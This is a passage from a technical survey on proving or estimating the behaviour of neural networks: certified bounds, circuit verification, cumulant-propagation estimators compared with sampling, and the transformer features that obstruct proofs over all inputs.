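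Later methods tighten the bounds on individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives better bounds for softmax, which let a verifier confirm robustness on significantly more of 500 test images for small networks with attention.

Another improvement uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three weights, which earlier bounds place in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The three lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the weights could vary independently, the first two could both be 0.5, and the verifier couldn't determine which token gets the most attention.

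### Small regions around one input

These verifiers mostly certify a small region around one sentence's embeddings, whereas the max-of-K proofs have to cover every combination of tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the regions usually extend only 3–7% of the way to the nearest replacement token. A region that small contains no other sequence, so covering every sequence would take at least one region for each, which is more work than brute force. Larger regions can include some synonym substitutions, but still only a tiny fraction of all sequences.

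Starting with a region large enough to contain every token's embedding would probably give bounds that allow almost any attention weights. For the output table of the max-of-K models, allowing any weights gives an accuracy bound of 0%.

Current work still mostly uses small input regions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformer verification "only sparingly so far". *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers only encoders, the type of transformer used for classification, and again verifies behavior within a given distance of a given input.

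*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies such methods to the attention heads inside pretrained models. It uses a more flexible kind of zonotope that represents the products of queries and keys exactly. Passing these shapes through one layer at a time worked badly in a four-layer test model, where the share of cases it could certify fell to zero by the third layer. The paper therefore approximates all the earlier layers at once by a single linear function around the input, plus an error term.

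The table shows how often it could certify that a head's most attended token stays the same. The third column gives the share of cases where a search found no counterexample, which estimates the highest rate any method could reach.

| Model and layer | Certified | No counterexample found | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
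| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the distances differ between models, but the gap between the first two columns is much wider for GPT-2's second layer than for its first. Each input to GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes.

The certificates beyond the first layer also aren't strict proofs, because the paper estimates the error term by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The paper does derive an error term that needs no sampling, but in the four-layer test model it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate.

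The method can still reveal something about a mechanism. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of the current name. Under a very small change to the embeddings, the certified rate was 100% for one head and 1.7% for the other. The paper also tested a much larger region that does include other real sentences, in this case five paraphrases of the same sentence, but only on the first layer of BERT-tiny.

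### Certified circuits in vision models

Verifiers can also check whether a simplified account of a network matches the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a model's behaviour on their own. Researchers usually look for circuits by removing components and testing the remainder on sample inputs. The new method instead requires the circuit's output to stay within a chosen tolerance of the model's output throughout a continuous region around each input.

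To check this, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and uses a standard verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. It starts with every component and removes each one in turn if the guarantee still holds without it. The table compares the results with those from the same procedure using samples. "Robust" means that the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

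| Images | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, certified | Average size, sampling | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

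The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so adding a few components was often enough to turn an unreliable explanation into a guaranteed one. Certification is slower than sampling, which takes less than a second.

A second guarantee, which closely resembles worst-case replacement, is that the circuit stays close to the model for all values the remaining components could produce on inputs in a given region. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by setting the other components to zero passed this test 38–58% of the time, and those found using average values passed 33–63% of the time.

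They also show why removing components one at a time can be misleading. In their toy example, one component computes the right answer alone, and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, so each seems necessary, but removing both leaves it working. Someone choosing which paths a proof should track could make the same mistake. The researchers prove that their one-by-one method avoids this problem if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions.

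All the experiments use vision models from the verification literature, not language transformers. The guarantees cover only whether the circuit agrees with the model, so a certified circuit may reproduce the model's wrong answers.

### Is there a proof about all inputs for two layers?

There doesn't appear to be a published proof, shorter than brute force, that bounds the accuracy of a trained transformer with two or more attention layers over all its input sequences. The closest work either restricts the inputs or covers only one attention layer.

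*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about a GPT-2-sized model over a set of inputs that the researchers specify in advance. They removed the model's normalization after training and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks over 1,280 prompts. The check covers actual token sequences in a deep model, but 1,280 prompts are few enough to run one by one, so the result doesn't show that the method can replace an exhaustive check when there are too many sequences to run.

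*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove exactly how many heads a one-layer attention-only transformer needs to compute any yes-or-no function that depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. The theorems cover what some choice of weights could compute, not what a particular trained model does. The paper presents them as a first step towards tools for following features through several layers.

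## Can averages be passed between layers instead of worst cases?

Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds must contain every value that a layer could produce, so they tend to widen with depth even when the values don't. Another option is to pass on averages over random inputs, such as the mean of each number in the network, how much it varies, and how it varies with the others. The method treats any relationship that this summary omits as absent, instead of assuming the worst case. The result estimates the network's average behavior and, unlike a bound, can be too high or too low.

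### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the idea behind such estimates. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tries to predict what neural networks do from their weights. Suppose you know the averages of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how they are related. The default guess is then

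$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

and you revise it if you later notice a connection.

Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$ below $N$. Known corrections, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raise this estimate by about 30%. But assuming independence without such corrections predicts just as many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

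A shared input can make the estimate wrong in the same way. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit that receives three random bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates does. Estimating one gate at a time gives each of these two gates a 3/8 probability of outputting 1. If they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability $2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac58$, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is 25%.

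### One linear layer and one product

Covariance propagation avoids many of these mistakes by tracking how each pair of quantities varies together. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 and $y$ is 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. Their means are 1 and 2, both variances are 1, and their covariance is 0. A linear layer computes $u = x + y$ and $v = 2x - y$, and the next step computes $p = uv$.

For the linear layer, the means follow the same formulas as the values, so $u$ has a mean of 3 and $v$ a mean of 0. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\Sigma$ is the table of the inputs' variances and covariances, the table for the outputs is $W \Sigma W^T$. This gives $u$ a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$, $v$ a variance of $4 + 1 = 5$, and the pair a covariance of $2 - 1 = 1$. These are all exact, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

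The mean of the product is also exact:

$$\mathbb{E}[uv] = \mu_u \mu_v + \text{Cov}(u,v) = 3 \times 0 + 1 = 1$$

Without the covariance, the estimate would have been 0. The variance of the product is harder, because it depends on relationships that means and covariances don't record. The method fills the gap by assuming that $u$ and $v$ follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

$$\text{Var}(uv) = \sigma_{uv}^2 + 2\sigma_{uv}\mu_u\mu_v + \sigma_{uu}\sigma_{vv} + \sigma_{uu}\mu_v^2 + \sigma_{vv}\mu_u^2 = 1 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 45 = 56$$

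| | $x$ | $y$ | $u$ | $v$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Case 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| True mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| True variance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 46 |
| Estimated variance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 56 |

The estimated variance is about 22% too high. The next layer would start from that number, so the error can spread. Interval arithmetic would show only that $p$ is between −15 and 15.

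A ReLU neuron needs a different rule, which again assumes a normal distribution. If the neuron's total input has mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 0.

### Random errors cancel and worst cases add

If 1,000 errors of size 1 have independent random signs, their sum is typically about 32 in magnitude. A worst-case bound has to allow for a sum of 1,000, which is why the recursive bound on the remainder of the max-of-K score table was so loose. An estimate that presumes the errors are independent doesn't have to allow for that case.

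But the presumption can also produce an estimate that is too low. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers with random matrices, the row difference was about 30% smaller than the trained model's, so a proof that used that smaller figure as its bound would be invalid.

### Relationships that pairs don't show

Covariances can miss a relationship completely. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A network computes $xy$ in two separate places, then multiplies the two results. The rule for the covariance of a product with some other quantity $z$ is

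$$\text{Cov}(xy, z) = \mu_x\,\text{Cov}(y,z) + \mu_y\,\text{Cov}(x,z)$$

Both means are 0, so the method treats the two copies of $xy$ as unrelated and estimates the average of their product as 0. The true average is $\mathbb{E}[x^2y^2] = 1$.

To catch this, the method has to track three quantities at once. A third-order cumulant is the part of $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ that means and covariances don't account for. Here, the cumulant of $x$, $y$ and one copy of $xy$ is 1, and including it gives the right answer. Cumulant propagation extends this to any chosen order and treats higher cumulants as zero, as they are for a normal distribution.

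The computation required grows much as it does for interaction order. A layer with 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order entries, 17 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order entries, although symmetry makes many of them duplicates.

Tracking only some of the entries to save work can produce impossible results. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three quantities with means of 0 and variances of 1, where $X$ and $Y$ have a covariance of 0.9, as do $Y$ and $Z$. If the untracked covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is set to 0, the estimated average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ is −1.2, but a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient repair of this kind for higher cumulants.

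More information can also make an estimate worse. A proof that produces two valid bounds can keep the tighter one, but there is no general way to tell which of two estimates is closer to the true value.

### Tests on random networks

Without the guarantee, a method has to do better than sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares cumulant propagation with sampling on networks made only of ReLU layers, with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Cumulant propagation had to estimate each output's average for the particular weights it received, without running the network on any input.

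They tracked cumulants up to order 1, 2, 3 or 4 and measured squared error against an average over about 17 billion samples. These are the results of their best versions at width 256, compared with sampling that used the same number of operations.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

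The operation counts somewhat overstate the method's practical speed. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that, on a real computer, the method often takes longer than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

Width helps because different neurons in a wide random network are nearly uncorrelated. If two neurons' inputs have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of $c$, their ReLU outputs have a covariance of about $c/4 + 0.08c^2$, plus smaller terms. At a width of 256, $c$ is typically about 1/16, so the first term alone is within about 2% of the correct value. But a neuron's input has a covariance of 1 with itself, and in that case the first term gives 0.25 while the correct value is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error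 stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ for width $n$ and cumulant order $K$. For a fixed depth and small enough errors, the paper's best algorithm provably needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and concerns the average error over random weights, so the error for an individual network can be larger.

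The advantage is greatest for rare events. In another test, the last layer output whether a value exceeded a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, third-order propagation estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Most sets of 5,695 samples would contain no such event.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to other random problems, including random logical formulas and matrix permanents.

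### What happens in deeper networks

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) say the methods "break down as the depth grows". They launched a public contest to find better ones and allowed any approach, including sampling.

The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant posted on the contest's forum in August 2026, reports that propagating only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Higher orders didn't solve the problem, because the gain from ARC's third-order code fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory. The survey covers only entries whose makers described them, and the leaders published nothing, so a better method may exist.

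One entrant found that an error in a mean passes to the next layer at roughly its original size, so errors accumulate over the 32 layers. They grow more slowly than worst-case bounds, which grow exponentially, but still enough to make the method lose to sampling. Another entrant cut the squared error to about a third by multiplying every estimate by 0.992. Part of the error must therefore have been a shared bias, which doesn't cancel as independent errors do.

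The two approaches can be combined. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry for the second phase, which used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. The entry gave 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling, and improved on its baseline by about a quarter.

### Why training makes it harder

Low-order cumulants work for random networks because the higher ones are small, but training can make particular high-order relationships large. In the modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. An estimator that treated these phases as independent would predict that the neurons' contributions cancel out and that the network therefore scores the right answer no higher than the others.

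The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes a similar point about a network with one hidden layer and trained output weights. The largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so dropping the high-order ones might not give a good approximation. ARC proposes supplying the estimator with "advice" about which relationships matter and updating it at each step of training. The advice could be as large and as unreadable to people as the network, whereas the max-of-K proofs rely on an explanation that a person found.

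In the max-of-K proofs, a wrong explanation can only lower the bound, but bad advice could push ARC's estimate either way, because ARC does not require its estimator to verify the advice. ARC hopes instead to guarantee that its estimates are accurate on average over the randomness in training.

Even very small trained networks have proved difficult. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that a substantial effort to understand a 432-parameter model failed. The max-of-K models have 8,320 weights, but the output table shows that a proof about them can succeed without a full explanation. None of the tests against sampling covers a trained transformer, and ARC lists even random transformers as a future problem.

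### When is an estimate enough?

Random sampling is hard to improve on for estimating ordinary accuracy. Running a max-of-K model on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy of 99.92% with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. That margin of error is valid as long as the lists are drawn at random, however the model works.

ARC nevertheless conjectures that, given suitable advice, every network has a "mechanistic" estimator at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The term has no formal definition yet, but it roughly means that the estimate is deduced from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, but its known structure would lead us to expect an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate for those 100 inputs only, until there was a reason to expect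 the same output on others. The argument for the conjecture is that if the true average differs from the estimate by more than chance allows, some structure must explain the difference, and the advice can include that structure.

A stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, is very likely false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample to a closely related statement. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and they verified it in Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the weaker conjecture. They had hoped to use strict outperformance as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic", which would have made it easier for AI systems to search for such estimators.

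These estimates are most useful for failures too rare to sample. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, which is too small to confirm by sampling in practice. But if some hidden mechanism makes all three occur together, the probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. A proof that each condition has a probability of at most $10^{-6}$ would show only that the catastrophe's probability is also at most $10^{-6}$, but that weaker bound would hold in both cases.

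## Which features of modern language models break the factoring?

Unlike the max-of-K models, current language models have large vocabularies, normalization and many attention heads per layer, and most encode positions differently. Some of these differences only make the tables larger, while others invalidate a step of the proof.

### How large do the tables get?

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have 201,088. The memory figures below assume four bytes per entry.

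| Vocabulary | Pairs | Triples | Memory for one pair table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (max-of-K) | 4,096 | 262,144 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 10 gigabytes |
| 201,088 (gpt-oss) | $4.0 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 162 gigabytes |

The cubic proof's computation grows as $V^3K^2$ for $V$ tokens and sequences of length $K$. In the max-of-K experiments, it took about five to ten times $V^3K^2$ operations. Assuming a factor of eight, the same proof for GPT-2's vocabulary and maximum length of 1,024 tokens would take about $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3. For gpt-oss, which reads up to 131,072 tokens, it would take almost 4,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Even a cubic proof therefore takes a lot of computation at this scale, and these figures cover only one head in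 one layer.

### Several heads in one layer

The split into tables still works when a layer has several heads, like the 12 in each layer of the smallest GPT-2, because each head has its own score table and output table. But the theorem about pure sequences fails. With one head, replacing copies of one token with another can move the rival's logit in only one direction relative to the correct token's logit. With two heads, the change is the sum of two such effects, and that sum can rise and then fall.

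Suppose a list has two free positions, and its last position holds the largest token. The first head gives token $x$ nine times the weight of any other token, and attending fully to $x$ adds 10 to the rival. The second head does the same for token $y$. Without the contributions of these two heads, the rival is 12 behind.

| Free positions | First head | Second head | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
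| $x$, $x$ | 9.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| $x$, $y$ | 8.2 | 8.2 | +4.4 |
| $y$, $y$ | 0 | 9.5 | −2.5 |

The model is right on both pure sequences but wrong on the mixed one. A valid repair is to find the worst pure sequence for each head separately and add the results. In this example, the sum gives the rival a lead of 6.9. No single sequence produces a lead that large, and the overestimate can grow with every head.

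An exact fix requires checking mixtures of more tokens. If we ignore positions, allow fractional copies, and hold each head's softmax denominator fixed, the total is linear in the number of copies of each token. With $H$ heads, this gives $H + 1$ constraints, so the worst mixture needs at most $H + 1$ different tokens. For 12 heads that is 13 tokens, and there are far too many combinations of 13 tokens to check them all.

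### Rotary positions add distance

Most newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, explain that the attention score then depends on the distance between the two positions. The score still involves only two tokens but no longer splits into a token part and a position part.

The rotation acts on two coordinates at a time. If it turns them by an angle $\theta$ per position, they contribute the following to the score of a token $d$ positions back:

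$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos(d\theta) + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin(d\theta)$$

Each bracket depends only on the two tokens, so in the first layer it is a pair table. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 pairs of coordinates, so 64 tables give its exact scores at every distance. Rotary positions also remove the need for PVOU, the table of position effects on the logits, because they don't change what the head copies.

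The pure-sequence argument doesn't survive, because it relied on each weight being a token factor times a position factor. With rotary positions, one token might draw the most attention from nearby and another from far away, so the worst list may contain both. For a single head, there is another way to find it. Let $w_i$ be the weight of position $i$ before softmax divides by the total, $v_{t_i}$ the effect of attending to its token on the rival's lead, and $c$ the effect of the direct path. Because the total weight is positive, the rival is behind exactly when

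$$\sum_i w_i\,(c + v_{t_i}) < 0$$

Each term involves only one attended token, so a proof can pick the worst token for each position separately. This covers all lists with a given last token, largest token and rival as a single case. But the proof has to consider four tokens at once, which gives $6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations at each distance for GPT-2's vocabulary. A single rare failure would also prevent the proof from certifying any list in that case, so a proof about average accuracy would still need a way to set aside unsafe tokens.

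### Normalization ties each contribution to the total

Nearly all large language models normalize the residual stream before a component reads it. Layer normalization computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that neighbouring matrices can absorb everything except the division by $\sigma$.

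That division breaks path expansion, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream. Suppose one component writes $(2, -2, 0, 0)$. Alone, it has $\sigma = 1.41$, so the first number becomes 1.41. If another component adds $(0, 0, 4, -4)$, $\sigma$ rises to 3.16 and the first number falls to 0.63, although the second component added nothing to it.

Normalization causes little trouble for the factoring in a one-layer attention-only model. With rotary embeddings, each position's vector before attention depends only on its token, so a proof can normalize each row of the embedding table once and continue as before. With added position embeddings, the vector also depends on the position, so the proof needs a row for every combination of token and position. The last normalization divides all the logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change which logit is largest unless $\beta$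 adds an offset.

Factoring becomes seriously difficult when an MLP or a second attention layer reads a residual stream that already mixes many tokens. Heimersheim (2024) says in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that a transformer can't be decomposed well into paths unless the normalization is approximated. Researchers usually do this by freezing the normalization's scale $\sigma$ at its value on one input. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, this misjudged the attention heads' direct effects on the correct logit by 49% on average.

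*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes an entire transformer as one linear operator, including normalization, without freezing the normalization in advance. But the operator changes with the input, so it doesn't reduce the number of inputs a proof has to check. A proof could instead bound $\sigma$ from above and below over all inputs. How well this works depends on how much $\sigma$ varies. In GPT-2, the vector at the first position is often almost ten times as long as the others, so that position would probably need its own case.

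### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues removed the problem from existing models by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one normalization block at a time. They fine-tuned the model between removals to let it adapt, and added a penalty that kept $\sigma$ similar across positions. The table compares the results with the better of two models that kept normalization, the original and a fine-tuned copy. The loss is an average over a filtered collection of texts called the Pile.

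| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with normalization | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization usually raises the loss only slightly, but it raises it much more on a few sequences. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalization had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused the difference. The filter had removed sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as control characters, but a proof about all inputs would have to cover those sequences.

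Normalization can help a proof as well as hinder it, because it limits the length of the vector that the final matrix multiplies, which limits how large any logit can get. Baroni and colleagues did not try to prove anything about all inputs, and their models still have softmax, many layers and nonlinear MLPs.

### Expert routing

Many large models replace their MLP layers with a mixture of experts. Each of these layers contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores the experts at each position and runs only the few with the highest scores. The models that Roy and colleagues trained use 1 to 3.5 billion weights per token, out of 57 to 176 billion in total.

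Routing multiplies the number of cases. The larger gpt-oss model picks 4 of 128 experts at each position in each layer, which allows 10,668,000 different sets. Routing can also make the output jump, because a tiny change in the stream can swap one expert for another when their scores are almost equal. As a result, no Lipschitz constant limits how much the layer magnifies a change.

There appears to be no published work on routing as an obstacle to proofs of this kind, but a partial repair seems possible. A router's scores are usually linear in its input vector. Comparing two experts is then like comparing two logits, and a one-layer proof could use the same tables to show which experts the router selects for a whole family of lists. If two experts' scores were too close to show which was higher, the proof would have to allow for either expert.

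### Attention over three tokens

Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019), in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, introduced a version of attention whose scores compare three positions instead of two. The last position has a query $q$, and every other position has two keys, $k$ and $k'$. The score for a pair of positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_l q_l\, k_{i,l}\, k'_{j,l}$$

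Softmax then runs over all pairs of positions. The head multiplies each pair's two value vectors entry by entry and outputs the weighted average of the products. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (2025) extends this to any number $N$ of positions besides the query's, with $n^{N+1}$ scores for a sequence of length $n$.

This raises the interaction order even in the first layer. The score depends on the last token and two attended tokens, and the effect on a logit depends on both attended tokens and the output, so each weighted term involves four tokens instead of three. The pure-sequence argument also fails, because if $u$ free positions hold the same token, the number of pairs made of that token grows with $u^2$, and a ratio of two quadratics can rise and then fall.

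*Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (Das, Gupta and Gupta, 2026) shows when triple attention reduces to ordinary attention. If each pair's weight is one number for the first position times another for the second, the head's output is two ordinary attention outputs multiplied entry by entry. However, the head then loses the ability to choose the second token based on the first, which was the reason for comparing three tokens.

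Their own layer is a compromise that replaces the exponential of each score with a sum of 128 products. In each product, one factor depends on the last token and one of the two attended tokens, and the second factor depends only on the remaining attended token. They did this to cut the computation from cubic to quadratic in the sequence length, but it would also help a proof. In a first layer of this type, 128 pair tables and some much smaller ones would give every three-token weight exactly. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about $3 \times 10^{11}$ numbers instead of $1.3 \times 10^{14}$. A 24-layer model with six of these layers reached a loss of 2.32, compared with 2.35 for a similar model with ordinary attention in those layers, but they trained only one model of each type, at one size.

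Triple attention is still experimental. Roy and colleagues used it in every fourth layer, and limited each query to 512 positions for one key and 32 for the other. It brought no gain at 1 billion active weights, but at 3.5 billion it lowered the loss on four benchmarks by 0.5% to 2.3%. They describe their code as far from ready for production.

### Layers made of polynomials

Other researchers have changed the architecture to make it easier to analyse. A bilinear layer avoids the splitting problem of ReLU neurons by multiplying two linear functions of the stream:

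$$\text{output} = D\,\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big)$$

If $x$ is a sum of contributions from $n$ tokens, multiplying out the brackets gives $n^2$ terms, each involving at most two tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a third-order tensor, a table with three indices, describes such a layer exactly, so researchers can analyse it from its weights alone. Most current models use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which applies one extra nonlinear function to $Lx$.

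The drop in performance seems modest. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports that bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers in language models and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that language models with 500 million weights needed about 4% more training data to match the loss of a standard model. Its author's estimate, after caveats, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

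Those models also replace softmax. Bilinear attention multiplies two ordinary scores together and uses the product directly as the weight, with no exponential and no denominator. This would greatly simplify the one-layer proof. If $A[q, t]$ is the weight that the last token $q$ gives to token $t$, the logit of $r$ is

$$\ell_r = \text{EU}[q, r] + \sum_i A[q, t_i]\, \text{EVOU}[t_i, r]$$

Here EU and EVOU are the direct-path and output tables. Changing one token now changes only its own term, so choosing the worst token at each position separately would give the worst list for any rival. A proof wouldn't need pure sequences, and further heads would only add terms of the same kind.

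Depth makes the factoring difficult again because the degrees of successive layers multiply. Bilinear attention is a polynomial of degree 5 in the residual stream and a bilinear MLP has degree 2, so one block with both has degree 10, and 12 blocks have degree $10^{12}$. In the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, its author agrees that expanding such a model by order would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially.

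Researchers can answer some questions without the expansion. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two polynomial networks using the cosine of the angle between their weight tensors, which they compute layer by layer without writing out the full tensors. Before computing it, they remove differences that don't affect the function. For example, $3x_1x_2 + x_2x_1$ and $2x_1x_2 + 2x_2x_1$ have different coefficients but are the same polynomial. The cosine is then 1 if and only if the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive factor.

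This theorem covers all inputs and requires no data. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Their measure detected the change, which comparisons of outputs on clean images missed. They also applied the measure to a two-layer attention model trained on text.

But the theorem is about whether two networks are equal, not whether either is accurate. Using it to prove accuracy would require a second network known to give the right answers, and a trained network would almost never match that network exactly. With their version of the measure, a similarity just below 1 limits the average difference over normally distributed inputs. It doesn't directly limit the largest difference over all token sequences, so it can't replace a worst-case bound.

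### Transformers that turn into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, limited the interactions more severely. Their residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables, each with a small number of possible values and its own place in the vector. Each attention head reads one variable as the query and one as the key, and a table of zeros and ones specifies which values match. The head copies a value from the nearest matching position. Each MLP is a lookup table, with two inputs in most of the experiments. After training, the researchers convert the model into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

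This removes the softmax denominator. Whether a head attends to a position depends on the tokens in between, but only on whether any of them matches, which is much easier to track than their total weight. In principle, a standard program verifier could check the result.

The loss of accuracy was larger than for polynomial layers. On seven simple tasks, such as sorting and reversing short strings, five programs were more than 99% accurate, but one that ranked tokens by frequency reached only 76%. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers. They did better at finding names in news sentences, where the program scored 76.1 and the standard transformer 70.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because for many tasks a person can write a perfect program of this form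 that the method fails to find.

They measured accuracy but didn't prove a bound over all inputs. For the shortest tasks, they could have proved one by brute force, since eight positions with eight possible tokens each give about 16.8 million strings, the same as the number of max-of-K lists of length 4.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lets the variables be ordinary numbers, which widens the range of tasks. Each small MLP takes two of them as input, and a program searches for a formula that fits the MLP's behaviour. The search uses validation data, so the code only approximates the model. A proof about the code would apply to the network only with an additional bound on the difference between the two.

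### Redesign the model or understand it better?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue for redesigning networks because ordinary ones don't seem to allow a comparison that is independent of data, unaffected by irrelevant differences in the weights, and feasible at scale. If polynomial models really take only a few percent more compute to train, exact algebra may be worth the extra compute.

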